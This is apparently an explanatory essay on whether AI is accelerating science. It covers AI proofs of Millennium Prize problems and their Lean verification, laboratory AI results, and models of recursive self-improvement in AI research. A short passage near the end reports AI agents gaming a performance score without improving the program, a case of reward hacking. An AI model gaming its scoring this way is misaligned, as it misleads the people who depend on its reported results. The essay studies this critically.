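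The danger of too many papers depends on how readers choose among them. Suppose a field produces 1,000 manuscripts a year, of which 100 are important, and a scientist has time to read 100 chosen at random. She will find about ten important ones. If AI adds another 1,000 manuscripts, none of them important, she will find about five, although the field has made as many discoveries as before. A filter that removed half of the unimportant manuscripts and kept all the important ones would bring her back to nearly ten. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI "reviewer agents" could do some of this filtering by checking methods and claims, but they are unsure whether such agents would help or create new problems.

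## AI results in mathematics and in the laboratory sciences

Mathematicians already have the kind of filter that other scientists lack, at least for correctness, because a computer can check a suitably written proof of any length, even if nobody has read it. Mathematics is also where AI results look least like a continuation of the old trend. Between September and November 2026, AI companies and their employees announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, including one from 1859.

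### What Lean checks

Mathematicians normally leave out steps of a proof that an expert can fill in. In the programming language Lean, they have to write out every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic and earlier steps. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

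Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Suppose someone sets out to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so Lean will accept a very short, valid proof of a trivial theorem.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

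Eight days later the questions had their hardest test. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and it places all the zeros that matter on a single line. Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered the four questions in his favour:

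- The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not some variant of it.
- Several kernels accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

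The first question was easy here because Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis fits on one line and Alpöge hadn't written it. It can be much harder. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists examined the claim. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. A computer could check the logic, but experts needed two weeks to check what the theorem meant.

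### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and the Yang–Mills question. A third problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model translated it into Lean in 17 hours.

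The proof came as a 166-page paper and a separate Lean file. In early October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code describes a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the computer has certified only the proof in the code, and mathematicians still have to check the paper by reading it.

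On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer audited the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems, or about 234, and to have solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier research.

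(Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs at about a third instead of 42%. OpenAI said it would add Lean files as it obtained them, so the two counts may have been made at different times or counted different things.)

Some of the papers without a Lean proof also depend on one another. One 62-page paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the main result would have a 14% chance of failing.

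OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of the question of the smallest area a needle can sweep as it turns. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof for any number of dimensions. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. OpenAI published the AI's output for these two results. The third was the Yang–Mills proof, whose 1,147-page explanation stayed with the committee for a month.

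The committee accepted the Yang–Mills result on 10 November, but commentators disagree about how much of the prize problem it solves. The problem has two parts: proving that the theory exists and proving that it has a "mass gap", which would rule out massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof solves the first part but contributes nothing to the second. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes that it solves even the first part. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description excludes "weak existence" proofs, which establish that some limiting theory exists but not enough of its properties, and he thinks OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

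Woit and the committee don't necessarily contradict each other. The committee said in November that the construction passed its tests for being Yang–Mills theory, and the institute could accept that and still ask for more. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit makes a stronger complaint about OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "completion of the Standard Model" of particle physics. The construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs, so OpenAI's description seems to go well beyond its theorem on this point.

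These were the main claims and the outside checks on them by early December 2026:

| Claim | What outsiders have checked | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown (OpenAI, 8 September) | Hansen's team thinks the Lean code reflects a solution | The paper, which doesn't match the code |
| 372 problems (OpenAI, 6 October) | An audit counted complete Lean proofs for 42% | Whether formal statements match the problems; papers without Lean proofs |
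| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI, 26 October) | OpenAI released the output for experts to study | What the results mean and how the arguments work |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI, 26 October) | A committee accepted the formal theorem after adding stronger tests | The mass gap; whether the theorem meets the prize conditions |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Several groups certified both the statement and the proof | A complete explanation that people can read |

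The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is the best-supported of these results. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A group at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length, and that version also passed.

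The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules predate AI (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians (Business Standard, *Riemann puzzle*), so a decision could not come soon even for a proof made without AI.

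On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also posted a paper with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the fluid proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

### How large a break?

Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 26 years before September 2026. In the eleven weeks that followed, AI systems produced a certified proof of a second, a formal proof of a third, and a disputed partial proof of a fourth. Seven problems are too few to give a reliable rate, but it is hard to see these results as a continuation of the earlier pace.

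Some of these problems were closer to a solution than their fame suggests. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be solved next. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem description, believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have solved the problem by the 1990s. If he is right, the field had too few people able and willing to complete a very complicated programme, and AI made up for the shortage.

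The 372 problems are a broader sample, but there is no comparable figure for earlier years. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, on a list ranked by AI systems. Those 90 could represent nine years' work or ninety, depending on whether mathematicians usually solve ten of the listed problems a year or one. A yearly count from an older list would be more informative, such as the large collection of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Google DeepMind says its AlphaEvolve system helped Terence Tao solve some of these, but a sudden rise in the count could partly reflect new attention to problems that few people had tried.

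OpenAI's success rate is easier to establish. Its model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or 6% counting only claimed full solutions. Leech and colleagues compare this with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The problems were different, so the lower rate shows how much a success rate depends on who chooses the problems, not that the model had got worse.

The cost was low. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost $0.4 million to $4 million. At a wage of $150,000, that would pay for 3 to 27 effective researchers for a year, and no group of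 27 mathematicians settles hundreds of open problems in a year.

The full cost of the research is higher. This figure leaves out the cost of developing the model, and at least one of the most important results, on the zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure. The Navier–Stokes proof had also taken about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), thousands of times as many as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. But once a model exists, using it on another problem seems very cheap.

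There is a better before-and-after comparison for formalization, which means translating proofs into a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took from January 2003 to August 2014. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by 9 November the company said it could do the same work in 30 hours. As recently as May, according to Quanta Magazine, a Meta paper that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors.

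Almost all of that gain came in writing the formal proof, since checking it was never the slow part. One kernel checked the Riemann proof in 28 minutes using 80 parallel processes. Faster formalization also helps with older mathematics. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Three withdrawals among 372 new results seem less alarming by comparison, although a minor error is very different from a withdrawn proof.

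None of this establishes whether mathematics has a new growth rate. A new model could immediately solve the problems within its reach and then no more, which would be a level shift. The results since August look more like several jumps in a row. OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training its model on 28 August and that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. The Riemann proof came from a different company two months later. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also announced separate proofs on VP versus VNP, a central question about the difficulty of algebraic computations. But these results cover only about three months, which is too short to rule out a level shift, and a pause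 next spring would make one look more likely.

### Answers without explanations

The number of solved problems is also a poor measure of what mathematicians have learned. One of the October papers proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The new bound limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For primes below 10²⁴, that is an error of up to about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented if true. Less than seven weeks later, Alpöge's proof implied it and much more. A list of solved problems would count both results, although the second makes the first redundant as a fact about primes and only the first's method might still be useful.

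James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that mathematicians had found it very hard to extract any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. The Riemann hypothesis shows the problem more clearly, because almost nobody doubted that it was true. Mathematicians had already built a large body of work on that assumption, and they wanted a proof to explain why it was true. Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out.

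Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, who in his view had found the right book in a library of all possible books and hadn't claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari added that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

Calegari's view seems more useful for measuring progress. Mathematicians learn from a certified proof whether a conjecture is true and that at least one route leads to the answer, so nobody wastes years looking for a counterexample. A proof can be useful even before anyone understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture made his own work easier, though he doesn't know whether anyone understands it, according to AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном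 положении из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

AI may help with explanation too. Within two days of Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the proof. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical language but proves none of them outright, so it isn't an explanation yet. However, the proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in how Claude and Alpöge had written it. It is unknown whether the underlying ideas are simple enough for people to reuse.

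Other objections concern the companies' conduct. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that Navier–Stokes could have shown how well people and AI work together but had turned into a messy battle. OpenAI had started on the problem on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related one. It finished five days later, proposed a joint announcement, then learned that the two had solved a different problem, about the Euler equations. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first. The Yang–Mills committee also found that OpenAI's submission doesn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

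OpenAI responded on 21 September by working with an independent advisory group of mathematicians that includes Hairer. The group advises on how to review and publish results, but NPR reports that it has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new ones. For the October release, OpenAI set up procedures for corrections and citations, and promised better-written papers and money for workshops. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

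Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, when the Yang–Mills paper was still secret, did not think the labs were keeping their promises of transparency. The committee said it delayed publication to release the proof together with an account of what the proof established. Its discovery that the first formal test was too weak is a fair argument for doing so. The committee released everything on 25 November anyway, because it thought physicists as a whole should set such a policy. Woit makes the better argument against the delay, which is that OpenAI had already publicized its claim, so secrecy prevented only criticism of it.

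### AI in the laboratory

The experimental sciences have promising examples of AI results, but nothing comparable to the list of theorems in mathematics. Most of these examples come from the companies that build the systems.

Google DeepMind reports that José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Before the team published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses. Within two days it returned five. The first was the team's own hypothesis, that the genetic elements involved acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between species. Penadés thinks having this idea at the start would have saved years. The team would still have needed experiments to establish that the first hypothesis was right and the other four were wrong.

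In a second example, Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his worked, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If exactly two of the five worked and the picks were random, both would be among the AI's three 30% of the time.

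Neither of these results has reached clinical testing. Nor has the candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, that was identified by Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse. A drug that works on cells may fail in animals, and one that works in animals may fail in people or harm them. The biologist Ran Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. A drug that an AI system designed this autumn therefore can't yet have been approved, and a flat number of approvals over the next few years would be little evidence of whether AI designs good drugs.

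A reader's comment under Blekhman's essay says that practical constraints in the laboratory shaped even the Robin result. The system proposed an experiment with a particular kind of cell taken from the eye, but the scientists used a standard cell line because it was available and quicker. The commenter also suggests testing a few of the AI's lower-ranked candidates alongside its top-ranked ones. If both groups succeed equally often, the ranking has added nothing. This comparison would need only a few extra tests, and it would show more about what AI contributes to choosing experiments than another report of a success.

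AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has the strongest claim to have changed laboratory science. It gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, so biologists know which parts of a prediction to trust. Specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold, which suggests that plentiful predictions made experiments more worthwhile. This is a better measure of its effect than the claim by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that it did a billion years of doctoral research in one. His figure counts every prediction as the years a student might once have spent determining a structure, but nobody would have paid for most of that work.

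The best-known discovery claim of autumn 2026 is in dispute. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something. But if the group already had the main findings, the case is much stronger evidence that AI can help complete or present a discovery than that it can make one.

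One randomized trial has also tested whether language models help people at the laboratory bench. It had 153 participants, all novices, and found no significant difference on its main outcome between those who had a language model and those who didn't. A trial of that size can miss a moderate benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result doesn't cover systems like those behind the proofs of autumn 2026. Trained biologists might also gain more or less than novices from an AI system's advice.

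### The price of a wrong guess

A system that makes a thousand guesses, only one of them right, needs a way to find that one. If a computer can check each guess in a minute, it can check all of them in 17 hours, or a hundred computers can do it in ten minutes. If each check is instead an experiment that takes a month, a laboratory that can run ten at once would need more than eight years to test every guess.

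Making more guesses therefore helps a lot in mathematics but little in the laboratory, where the gain has to come from better guesses. If one guess in ten succeeded, the same laboratory could expect about one success in its first month without running experiments any faster. But an AI model needs results to learn to guess better, and laboratory results come only as fast as the experiments can be run, whereas a model working on mathematics can have its mistakes pointed out thousands of times a day.

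Experimental results are also less final. Once several kernels have accepted a proof, nobody needs to check it again, but scientists have to repeat an experiment because it can fail due to a contaminated sample or succeed by chance. Lean leaves open whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and a laboratory test always leaves a similar question open. If a treatment protects liver cells in a dish, for example, researchers still have to find out whether that result corresponds to the disease in a patient. For the Riemann hypothesis, one line of code was enough to settle this kind of question, but in medicine it takes a clinical trial.

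Blekhman lists other things that slow biomedical research. Grants, when awarded, take 12 to 18 months from application. Mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and some must grow old before they can be used. Ethics committees and lawyers take months to approve experiments and data sharing. He calculates that if reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% share is illustrative and will be too low for some fields, but the scientists who reported that their bottleneck had moved to experiments and data collection were describing the same constraint.

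Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the experiments themselves. A San Francisco startup called Capable says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company got its speed largely by keeping its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and having veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speedup didn't come from AI. Capable's example also shows that some of the delay in ordinary laboratories comes from organization and money. That delay could shrink if good hypotheses became so easy to produce that it was worth paying to remove it.

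Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories but says that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. Experiments on cells also still have to wait for the cells to grow. Governments have begun to pay for shared facilities, including a $100 million American network. But the model that solved Navier–Stokes did so within about ten days of the start of its training, which suggests that a laboratory takes longer to build than a model takes to train.

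Totals can also be misleading when one field speeds up. Suppose mathematics produced 5% of all scientific discoveries and then began to produce ten times as many. The total would rise by 45% even if every other field's output stayed the same. If mathematics is instead counted as a step in other people's research that takes 5% of their time, making it instantaneous would let them finish only about 5% more projects, according to the bottleneck arithmetic in the growth models.

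Faster progress in mathematics helps other scientists more if they were waiting for the answers, but often they weren't. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, and Witten doubts that the existence proof will change how they work. Number theorists had long been deriving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the October result on the zeta function, since the algorithms it makes more certain already have fast versions that almost never fail.

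Results that overturn an assumption could matter more. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, there may be faster algorithms for tasks in biology and database management that computer scientists had given up trying to speed up. Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of Navier–Stokes could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on an aircraft's wing, though this would have to come from the ideas in a proof, which mathematicians are still trying to extract. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind calls mathematics an accelerated testbed for the rest of science. That is plausible for fields where a computer can score the answer, such as algorithm design. For other fields, mathematics in 2026 is mainly a preview of what happens when ideas stop being scarce. Chemists and biologists will face the same surplus of candidate ideas, but without a proof checker to sort them.

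## Research inputs and feedback in AI development

AI developers, like mathematicians, can often use a computer to score their ideas. Testing whether a piece of code runs faster may take minutes, while testing a new training method can require an expensive training run, but neither involves the long wait of an experiment on aging in mice. AI is also the only technology that can do research to improve itself. If this kind of feedback speeds up any field, AI development should be among the first.

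Fast progress alone doesn't prove that the feedback exists, because AI companies also expand their research far faster than other industries. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades only because chip makers kept increasing their research effort, and AI may be repeating that pattern at a higher speed.

### Measuring progress in AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 37 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch sees a faster trend since early 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year,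 compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Neither measure fits directly into the formula for research productivity. ECI points have no natural zero, so percentage growth in them is meaningless. A rise from 150 to 165 is 10% growth, but if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would be 30%. Time horizons do have a zero, but nobody knows how much better a model has to be to double its horizon.

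A more useful measure is the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers can train an equally good model with a third of the computing they needed a year ago, *algorithmic efficiency* has tripled. Efficiency is a ratio, like miles per gallon, so it has a meaningful growth rate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each point corresponds to about 17% more compute. If the index rises by the same number of points every year, the equivalent training compute is therefore growing exponentially.

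### Inputs that triple every year

Cunningham and colleagues also collected estimates of how fast the inputs to AI development are growing:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times |
| The world's AI computing capacity | 3.3 times |
| Staff of leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 times |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3 times |

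Price estimated that the number of scientists doubled every 10 to 15 years, whereas the staff of leading AI companies has doubled every 8 to 12 months.

To combine staff and computing into a single research input, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. If a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on computing that grows 3.3-fold, its research input grows about threefold. (The number of effective researchers would grow more slowly, because it depends on dollars spent, and each dollar buys more computing every year.)

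If research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, efficiency grows at a constant rate while research input keeps rising, so research productivity falls by two-thirds a year. In chips, a fall of that size took about 16 years. On these figures, AI has been an extreme case of the old pattern, in which steady exponential progress has required much faster growth in research.

Steady progress would be at risk if its inputs stopped growing so quickly. The workforce can't triple every year for long, and money for computing is limited too. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies still depend mainly on outside investors.

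### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The figure of threefold growth in efficiency is only one of several. Cunningham and colleagues list these:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times |
| Initial training, the largest models | 2.5 times |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3 times |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times |
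| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times |

Estimates for all stages of training should be higher because they include the later training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. But the estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year are both for the same thing. After three years, efficiency would be 43 times as high at the first rate and 1,000 times as high at the second. Recent growth is especially hard to estimate because there is little reliable information about how much computing companies have used to train models since 2024.

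Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the improvement that remains after accounting for extra training compute, much as economists calculate total factor productivity. The result therefore includes everything else that makes models better. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of this remaining improvement comes from better data.

Some algorithmic improvements hardly help small models and become useful only when a developer has enough compute to train large ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of compute. With 100 units of each, capability is 10,000. If AI researchers then raise efficiency to 1,000 while compute stays at 100, capability is still 10,000. In that case, even if AI systems invented better algorithms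 very quickly, capability would not rise until developers had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more compute. With less of it, they might have found other kinds of improvement.

### Returns to research in AI

When efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while research input quadruples. Tripling is 1.58 doublings and quadrupling is 2, so r is 0.79. This is below 1, the threshold above which feedback could accelerate growth if AI did all the research.

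Small changes in the assumptions move r across that threshold:

| Efficiency growth per year | r if research input doubles | r if it triples | r if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3 times | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 3.5 times | 1.81 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 10 times | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.66 |

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input and efficiency both triple, which makes r equal to 1. Their figure for input may already be out of date. They quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute counts as research input, total input has been growing faster than threefold, and comparing it with an old estimate of efficiency growth gives too low an r.

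Published estimates are similarly inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and got ranges on both sides of 1. They think accelerating growth is hard to rule out, but call their data on inputs and outputs very imperfect.

Eth and Davidson (2025) are more confident. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they read the evidence as showing that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) later modeled the speed and size of such an acceleration. A reader objected that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that the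 formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. The warning seems fair as to the forecast's precision, though guesses by people who do the work may still be better than nothing.

Even a reliable estimate of r above 1 would not settle whether progress will accelerate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that the simple feedback model assumes progress comes only from thinking. If progress also needs experiments that use a lot of computing power, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

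### Can thinking replace experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. More careful researchers might need fewer experiments, or learn as much from small ones. But if they eventually have to test every idea on a model near the largest size, a million additional AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

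Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from the size of this response and got 2.58. At that value, researchers can easily replace computing, so acceleration requires only that r exceed 1.

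Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing. The largest models grew so quickly that experiments at that scale became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments. Acceleration would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

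The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, each company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so Whitfill and Wu admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

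Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That makes the ratio of experiment compute to training compute nine, rather than one-third. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity if the ratio had stayed constant, but such a large discrepancy makes it doubtful that anyone knows how the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

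### What the companies report

AI companies report that AI is doing a growing share of their work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

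Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what.

OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. By OpenAI's definition, the intern can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

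These figures are all self-reported, and none measures how much faster research goes. Claude's share of the code can rise because engineers write less themselves, or because Claude writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. In either case, 80% of the code could contribute much less than 80% of the progress.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far such gains extend to ordinary software development. Among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, they compared those who used AI with similar ones who didn't. They counted "commits", the batches of changes that developers save. The first generation of tools, which completes lines as people type, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

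| Stage | Increase with all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Each stage added steps that still needed people, such as deciding what to build and whether it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At that elasticity, if the two start out equally important, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

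AI companies may do better than this. Their staff know the tools well, and a faster training program is useful to them even if no customer sees it. But research also involves work after the code is written, including deciding which result to believe and what to try next.

Kirgis and colleagues tested those stages in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers during training. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' own authors, who graded the results, rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. Ramez Naam, in a September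 post asking where the "intelligence explosion" was, also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

AI agents do better when a computer can score the answer. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, describes a test by the startup Weco in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another. The rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. Some of the apparent speedups along the way were false, because an agent working towards a score will also find ways to raise it without improving the program. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, hidden tests prevent this better than instructions not to cheat.

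### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November METR published the first detailed outside assessment of whether AI is speeding up a leading company's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing and employees, including results for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

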